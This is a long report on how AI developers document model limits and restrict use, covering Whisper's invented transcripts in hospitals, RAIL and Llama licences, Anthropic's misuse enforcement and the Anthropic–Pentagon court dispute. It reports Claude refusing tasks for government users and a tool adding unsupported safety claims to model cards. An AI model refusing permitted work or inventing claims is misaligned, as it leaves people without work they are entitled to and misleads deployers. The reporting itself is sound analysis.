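|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Results for combinations of factors | 44 | 41 |

Developers know things about a model that aren't recorded in its files, such as which uses went badly in practice. That may explain why people filled in the caveats more often than Gemini did. Hardly any of the developers had published results for combinations such as older women. This explains the last row, since neither people nor Gemini could report tests that had not been run.

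The same researchers built a second tool to rearrange existing cards into a standard format, with strict instructions to add nothing. It preserved a median of 93.8% of the information, but added unsupported text about intended users in 15 of the 48 cards and about ethical considerations in another 15. It often expanded the list of users to include groups such as businesses and educators. For one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it added broad claims about safety practices that were absent from the original. A deployer could easily mistake such claims for the developer's own assurance, a risk that an empty section does not carry.

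*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found similar gaps. It had ten language models write cards for models and datasets from research papers alone, and compared the results with 2,541 reference cards. The best performer, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. On average, the ten models completed more than 70% of straightforward fields, such as a model's basic details, but less than half of fields such as ethical considerations.

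Giving the Qwen model more source material barely improved its results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was poor at finding facts scattered through long documents. They had also used language models to write the reference cards, and the same Qwen model selected the evidence for them, which may have given it an advantage. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check. That seems right, since software can easily fill in the architecture and training details, leaving the developer's 40 minutes for the limitations.

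### Measuring conduct and harm

The experiments on readers and engineers took place in artificial settings, where participants usually had to pay attention to the material. Ten of Boyd's 11 participants with a datasheet read at least some of it, but they had an hour set aside, a $40 gift card and a researcher listening. One of the experts told Crisan and colleagues that, at work, some people read documentation only when they run into a problem. The download experiment avoided this artificiality because users did not know they were in a study, but it did not record what they did with the models.

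Intentions are even less direct evidence of what people do. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two short health lessons and analysed results from 592 Australian adults. They asked participants whether they intended to ask ChatGPT various health questions. Someone who sincerely intends to call a doctor may still ask a chatbot at night, when no surgery is open.

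None of these studies counted injuries, wrongful decisions or other harm to the people a model affects. One likely reason is the cost of running a large enough trial. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice harms one user in 1,000, and a warning would prevent 15% of those cases. A trial would need about 644,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that instead counted how often people accept a wrong answer would need about 1,550 people in each group if a warning cut that rate from 30% to 25.5%.

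A university team can afford only the smaller trial, but a company with millions of users could run the larger one by randomly varying its warnings. The company could easily measure whether people opened a source or asked a follow-up question. To find out whether they then took the wrong dose, it would need to collect information outside the chat, with their consent.

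## Whether restrictions on use hold in practice

A developer can try to prevent a use through advice, a licence, a usage policy or limits on access. Their success depends mainly on whether someone will notice a breach and be able to act on it.

### Advice in a card: Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and its licence forbids no uses. In the model card on Hugging Face, OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It also discloses that Whisper sometimes writes words that nobody spoke, probably because it tries to predict the next word as well as transcribe the sound. But OpenAI acknowledges in the card that, after release, it is "impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

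Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and cut the recordings into 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds. Their method had three steps:

1. They ran every clip through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.
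2. They used software to pick out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript.
3. They read those transcripts and confirmed that Whisper had invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total.

The method misses any clip for which Whisper produced the same invented words twice, so 1.4% is probably too low.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Other passages contained made-up names, family relationships or health conditions. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the comparison group. Silence or very faint sound made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the comparison group, and Whisper was more likely to invent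 text for clips with long pauses. This is a bad fault in a hospital tool because many patients speak with difficulty.

A rate of 1.4% per clip implies a much higher rate per conversation. A ten-minute consultation is as long as 60 clips, and if each clip independently has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.986⁶⁰, or about 57%. This may help explain why people who transcribed long recordings reported much worse results. One researcher told the Associated Press that he had found invented text in eight out of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

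That interview appeared in Burke and Schellmann's (2024) investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. They reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise appointments. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the investigation and the study are not fully independent, but the estimate of visits came from Nabla.

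Nabla replied that it did not use Whisper as OpenAI had published it. It wrote that it had spent three years and $5 million on its own version because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations", and that it had trained this version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Raison and Humeau, in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, reported that Nabla's version invented nothing when they ran it on the study's 187 clips. Nabla also requires clinicians to edit and approve each note.

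The test on the 187 clips is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's own updates had already removed most of the invented text from transcripts of those clips by December 2023. Koenecke and colleagues reran the clips that month and found problems in only 12. Chance cannot explain that fall, because in the spring Whisper had invented text in 312 of its 374 attempts to transcribe the same clips. A test on new recordings of patients would be better evidence about Nabla's model. Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, which the company justified on data-safety grounds, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could not check it against the recording.

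Nabla disregarded OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses, unless note-taking is not a "decision-making context". But it acted on the limitation that OpenAI had disclosed, and followed the card's recommendation to test Whisper thoroughly in the setting where it will be used. In this case, the description of the fault seems to have influenced a deployer more than the advice against high-risk uses did. It is unknown whether other companies were as careful.

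OpenAI can enforce restrictions on its speech recognition model only in the hosted version, though the risk to a patient is much the same when the model is downloaded. Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of the hosted version, while the card for the downloadable version recommends against them.

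Advice can also change as other companies pass it on. Microsoft's catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, replaces the recommendation against high-risk use with a suggestion that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". A hospital that read only Microsoft's entry could reasonably think careful use was acceptable.

The fault persists in 2026. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% on a different set of such recordings and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. These rates are far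 higher than 1.4% because none of the recordings contained speech, so any text Whisper produced was an error. The reduction suggests a developer could have corrected much of the fault instead of only warning about it, though the adjustment made Whisper slightly less accurate on speech.

A correction will not reach everyone who needs it. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers trained other speech models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so a defect in Whisper can spread to models with different names and model cards.

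### How a licence passes on its restrictions

A behavioural-use licence turns advice into a condition of using the model. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL. The version called OpenRAIL allows people to use, change and share a model freely as long as they observe a list of forbidden uses and pass the list on. It works like this:

1. A developer publishes a model with the licence and its list, which might forbid spreading false information to harm people.
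2. A second developer downloads the model and accepts the conditions by using it.
3. The second developer retrains the model. The result is a derivative, so the second developer must include the same forbidden uses in its own licence, but can otherwise choose its own terms.
4. A company builds an app on the derivative. It must observe the list and impose it on its users in turn.

OpenRAIL keeps certain uses forbidden through copyleft, the same mechanism that some open-source licences use to keep software free. If the second developer leaves out the list of forbidden uses, it breaks the original licence, but the company that builds the app may never learn that any restrictions existed.

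McDuff and colleagues counted the licences on Hugging Face and found very rapid growth.

| Date | Repositories with a RAIL licence | Share of all licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

By January 2024, RAIL was the second most common type of licence after Apache, a permissive open-source licence. It ranked fourth by downloads because some of the most popular models did not use it. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also forbids certain uses.

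Image generators were the most common type of model with these licences, largely because Stable Diffusion had one and people who adapted it had to keep the restrictions. So the count of 41,700 is better evidence that many developers copied the licence as required than that they chose it or obeyed it, and it does not mean that they all decided their models were dangerous.

McDuff and colleagues also compared seven licences and sorted their restrictions into 22 types. Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differ on medical and military uses. One type of clause forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system unless a medical professional oversees it. If OpenAI had attached that clause to Whisper, hospitals could probably still have used Nabla's tool, since a clinician approves every note.

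Llama 2's licence also forbids developers who build on the model to hide known dangers of their systems from users. This is an unusual use of a licence, because it makes documentation compulsory for those developers.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that organisations creating their own licences had added, removed and reworded restrictions. A company that combines several models may therefore face several versions of the same ban, and McDuff and colleagues expect it would usually have to comply with the strictest.

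### How often restrictions disappear

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project's developers removed restrictive clauses by publishing their work under a permissive licence.

Licences can also restrict uses that aren't harmful, such as commercial use, so the rate at which bans on harmful uses disappear may differ from 35.5%. The figure also covers only the step from a model to an application. If developers dropped restrictions at the same rate each time they adapted a model, about 27% of three-step chains would keep them throughout (0.645³).

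Carelessness could account for many of these losses. A developer who always publishes code under the same permissive licence may not think to check the model's terms. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares licences, and they report that it can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. But a tool like this detects missing text, not forbidden behaviour such as dangerous medical advice from an app that has the correct licence. Nor does the wrong licence mean that an app is harmful.

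The site that hosts a model can also enforce its licence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A host can act much faster than a court, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also has to interpret the licence, sometimes in politically sensitive cases.

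### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers oppose any limit on what people use software for. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, excludes licences that restrict use in a particular field, and gives business and genetic research as examples. By that definition, a model with a RAIL licence is not open source, even if people can copy it freely.

Part of the objection is that a developer has no standing to decide what other people may lawfully do. The rest is practical. Modern software combines hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could keep track of them all. Some widely used open-source licences also forbid adding restrictions, so McDuff and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on code with such a licence may be unable to use OpenRAIL at all. Criminals will ignore the lists, so the burden falls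 mostly on careful companies.

Supporters reply that without such restrictions, developers worried about misuse may not publish their models at all. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under these licences, and all four described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it might be used. Supporters also argue that legislation is slow and too general to reflect what a particular model does badly. A translation model that makes frequent mistakes is fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical or legal documents, and its developer is better placed than a legislature to say so.

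This reply works well for restrictions based on a model's measured faults, because the developer knows things that others don't. It works less well for a ban on military use, because the developer knows no more about the ethics than anyone else. A clause that forbids illegal use adds little beyond giving the developer its own grounds to act. McDuff and colleagues suggest a partial compromise, in which developers publish their code under an ordinary open-source licence and restrict only the model.

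### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Contractor and colleagues promoted these licences in 2020 as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable". In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that the licences are enforceable. They point out that companies had not gone to court to enforce their restrictions, so judges had not ruled on them.

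Their main doubt is whether copyright covers a model's parameters. A licence gives permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a protected work. The US Copyright Office has concluded that works without a human author do not qualify for copyright, and a model's parameters come from an automated process. If nobody owns copyright in the parameters, people need no permission to copy them, and the licence's conditions have little force.

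A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, which may exclude someone who received a copy from a third party. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override claims under state law that would give a company copyright-like control over something copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley think it could override even claims about material that nobody can copyright, as it already does with claims about facts.

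Henderson and Lemley do not regard this as entirely bad, because private terms can discourage honest research and competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. But legislators may take years, and until they act, a developer of an open-weight model would have few legal means to stop harmful uses.

A licence that would fail in court can still influence people. A large company's lawyers will usually tell it to comply rather than test the licence in court, and Hugging Face relied on a licence without suing anyone. Such a licence is weakest against people who do not care about their reputation or are beyond the reach of the courts.

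### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted the model into a system called ChatBIT for answering military questions. They had described it in a paper that June.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that a single outdated model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, Meta's research head, questioned how much the researchers could have achieved by training the system on only about 100,000 military dialogues.

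Meta may have been right that ChatBIT was unimportant, and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. But that argument defends the decision to publish Llama rather than the restriction on its use. Meta had no account to close and no realistic prospect of suing a foreign army. Outsiders learned of the breach only because the researchers published their work, so a military laboratory that published nothing would probably have escaped notice. The restriction did let Meta say that it had not approved the use, which is close to what critics of disclaimers complain about.

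A few days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. Whether the ban on military use applied now depended partly on which country's military wanted to use the model. Meta was free to make that choice, but it supports the open-source argument that such bans reflect a company's judgement and can change when its interests change.

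### Usage policies on hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for breaches and act on them. Anthropic did both in the cases it describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the activity into seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- influence operations, such as propaganda
- surveillance
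- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- development of conventional weapons
- distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model

The people responsible included suspected government spies, criminals and sellers of spyware. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

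These cases are strong evidence both that Anthropic enforces its policy and that people break it and do serious damage before the company acts. One suspected Russian espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check on the account holder's identity would have found the legitimate business whose key was stolen.

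Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they aren't evidence of how common breaches are. A separate analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating the cybersecurity parts of its policy. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The total number of violators would be about 924 if it caught 90% of them and about 8,320 if it caught 10%, and the share it caught can't be determined from the number of bans alone.

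Bans also have limited effect on people who can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. To find violators, a company has to screen what its customers type, though the great majority of them have done nothing wrong. A hospital or law firm could reasonably object to this screening on confidentiality grounds.

Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. It attributes the absence of malicious cyber activity on these models to their safeguards. That explanation is plausible, but Fable was released on 9 June 2026 and so was available for only part of the period. Mythos has had few users, all approved by Anthropic, so one would expect few cases however well its filters worked. The report would also omit any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

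The ban on distillation raises a different problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused Chinese companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. A copy might lack the original's safeguards, so the public has some interest in preventing this. But the ban also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company has commercial reasons to enforce that part of its policy vigorously, even if a breach harms nobody else.

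Usage policies may work less well on respectable customers whose uses are not clearly banned. Fox reports that Hint Health, which makes software for clinics, added OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper so that doctors could record consultations. OpenAI's policy prohibited some high-stakes decision-making, but a company could argue that its product only takes notes and that the doctor makes the decisions. An automated filter would not flag an ordinary medical conversation. To restrict such uses, the developer would have to define the ban much more precisely and ask customers what they are building.

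### Limits on access

The strongest way to restrict a model's use is to decide in advance who can use it. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The same skills that help a defender find a weakness help an attacker exploit it. A filter that checks only the request often can't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Anthropic relied partly on knowing who was asking.

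Governments can also impose limits. Soon after the June launch, a US export control directive interrupted access to the models. Anthropic responded with new safeguards and, after the government gave its approval on 26 June, restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way.

A company can also withhold a model entirely. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model than Mythos 5, which its report called Model 2. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks.

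On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader step in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause does not apply to models already on sale. Amodei also announced a separate six-week delay for Anthropic's next model, and said the delay could be extended if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

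The pause links a limitation to a restriction more directly than a model card does. Anthropic found that its filters were inadequate, said so, and accepted a commercial cost instead of releasing the models with a warning. Few users could have acted on such a warning, since the people most at risk from misuse are not Anthropic's customers.

But the pause depends on Anthropic's own judgement. Amodei's statement gives no figure for how often the filters fail or how good they must become, so outsiders cannot tell from it when the pause should end. Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could help check the filters if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

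Withholding a model from the public does not stop all use of it. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for programming and other work. During Anthropic's own tests, with no outside user involved, its models caused several of the incidents that the company disclosed in 2026. Amodei acknowledged this kind of risk by also delaying full internal use of one model while Anthropic strengthened its monitoring.

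Competitors can weaken the effect of a pause, as they did with GPT-2's staged release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread responsible practices, because job candidates and customers favour companies that have them and competitors then copy those companies. He says that other companies became much more interested in a practice after candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in this account, but outsiders could check whether other developers now hold back models until their filters improve.

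### Who can detect and stop a breach

| Tool | How a breach comes to light | Who can stop it | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in a card | Outside researchers or journalists find it | The deployer, or an authority with power over it | Hospitals adopted tools based on Whisper |
| Behavioural-use licence | Users reveal it in their own publications, or a host notices; software can find missing clauses | A host can remove a copy; a developer can sue, with uncertain prospects | Meta objected to the military use of Llama but could not prevent it |
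| Usage policy on a hosted model | The developer's filters and investigators detect it | The developer, by blocking requests or closing accounts | Anthropic banned 832 accounts, but some users did serious harm first |
| Limits on who gets access | The developer checks applicants and monitors approved users | The developer, or a government with authority over it | Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 and paused the general release of new models |

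A developer gains more control with each row, but only if it keeps the model on its own servers.

The amount of harm the stronger tools prevent also depends on what else is available. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for fraud, and the developer's filters and bans stop 60 of them. If 40 of those 60 find a comparable model elsewhere, the restrictions stop only 20 people from committing fraud with AI. Restrictions prevent more harm when no alternative can do what the model does, but that is also when legitimate users lose the most by being refused. Some customers are also powerful enough to fight the terms, as the Pentagon has done in its dispute with Anthropic.

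## What laws and courts say about disclosure and use restrictions

Until 2025, developers mostly chose what to publish about a model's limits. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require parts of a model card, and the first requirements took effect in August 2025. In 2026, American courts had to decide whether the government could exclude a developer that restricted the government's use of a model, and several states sued OpenAI over how safe it had made ChatGPT sound.

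### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider, usually the developer, must supply deployers with instructions for use. Under Article 13, which the European Commission's *Article 13* gives in full, these instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
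- its accuracy in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
- its performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- the measures that allow people to oversee it

The list resembles the 2018 model card but requires more on misuse. A developer filling in a voluntary card can just name an out-of-scope use, while a provider under Article 13 has to consider what will happen if deployers ignore the advice. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", a standard that would be hard to meet with either a blank section or a 300-page report.

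The invented skin-lesion classifier would probably count as high-risk, because the EU regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its provider could hardly argue that separate results for darker skin were inappropriate when accuracy there was 20 points lower. The provider would also have to do more than publish the gap, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and also inform deployers. American product-liability law similarly puts safer design before warnings.

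Gebru and colleagues criticised a draft that let developers of general-purpose AI avoid high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The final Act has no such broad exception, but Article 25 contains a narrower one. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original developer must normally give that company information and technical help. The developer does not have to do so if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, so a disclaimer can still leave the new provider without help it may need.

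None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed that date by 16 months, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The law firm VdA and the Slovenian regulator AKOS list other dates that changed or were added.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
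|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual abuse images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 December 2026, after a postponement |
| Instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027, after a postponement |
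| Instructions for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, after a postponement |

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. They have to publish only a summary of the training content, so they can meet these duties without publishing a model card.

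Annex XII lists the minimum information that providers must give companies that build on their model. This includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence and some details of the training data. The annex has no separate entry for failure modes or for results by group. A company that wants to know how often a model invents facts has to rely on the general duty in Article 53.

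The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a standard form for this documentation. Under "intended uses", a developer may describe either what the model is for or which uses it restricts or prohibits. The developer also attaches or links to its acceptable use policy, if it has one. The form could thus reinforce the habit Wan and colleagues found of listing banned uses more consistently than failures.

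Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but Article 53 also binds companies that did not sign. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption spares small teams some paperwork, but it also covers many of the models that other people download and retrain, and the model cards often omit what those people need to know.

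The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, was due to gain its full powers on 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the amending law did not change that date. Before then, a developer that supplied poor documentation faced little risk from the Office.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. These developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model. The report must state the model's intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on its use, and basic facts such as the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators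 were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose error rates or failure modes in ordinary use. A developer could comply without disclosing that its model often invents drug doses, as long as it states what the model is for. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That ban does not cover claims that a chatbot is safe for children or reliable on medicine, which are left to general consumer law.

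New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California normally allows 15 days. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police falls far short of a reportable incident under either law.

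The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. How much the auditors add will depend on what they may inspect and publish, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests those terms are the hard part to negotiate.

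### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

These laws require developers to disclose their restrictions on use. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over the separate question of whether a government has to accept such restrictions as a customer.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than the public's, which allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a person's decision. With those two restrictions in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200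 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told the Pentagon that the proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave". But Anthropic also argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values".

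The argument from reliability resembles an entry under "out-of-scope uses" in a model card. The Pentagon could test it, and a better model might make it obsolete. The argument from values would apply even to a model that never made mistakes, and Anthropic has no special knowledge that would settle it.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and repeated an offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

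The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo from Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close".

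### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law passed in 2010–11 | A wider procurement security law from 2018 |
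| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly restricting a product count? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, whatever the company's motives |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation | The court upheld the exclusion |

The laws' different wording explains part of the split. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It held that the wider law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

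The courts disagreed about the government's motive, although they were judging somewhat different acts. Lin also reviewed the announcements of 27 February, in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. A ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, even on civilian work, is hard to explain as a way to protect military computers. The appeals court considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a contract dispute is a more plausible reason for that.

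They also weighed the technical evidence differently. By August the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would secretly alter a future version, but Lin saw no specific evidence for this.

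In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas put more emphasis on training. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Pentagon would also need new versions, which Anthropic would train. However, the refusals that Lin describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Those refusals are weak evidence of how the version built for national security would behave.

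At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry about any large model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear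 the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a developer may limit a government's use

The case for the government rests on accountability. Voters choose a president and Congress, and the law already limits what the military may do. An unelected company that adds its own limits takes some of elected officials' authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

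Two incidents gave the Pentagon reason to worry about Anthropic's restrictions. By Michael's account, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of them. An officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to decide. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Still, the question alone left officials unsure what the contract allowed.

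The argument for the developer is that a supplier may say openly what its product is unfit for, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's terms could not have kept the military from getting AI. Anthropic's position would have been more troubling if it had been the only supplier, or if it had hidden the restrictions until the Pentagon depended on Claude.

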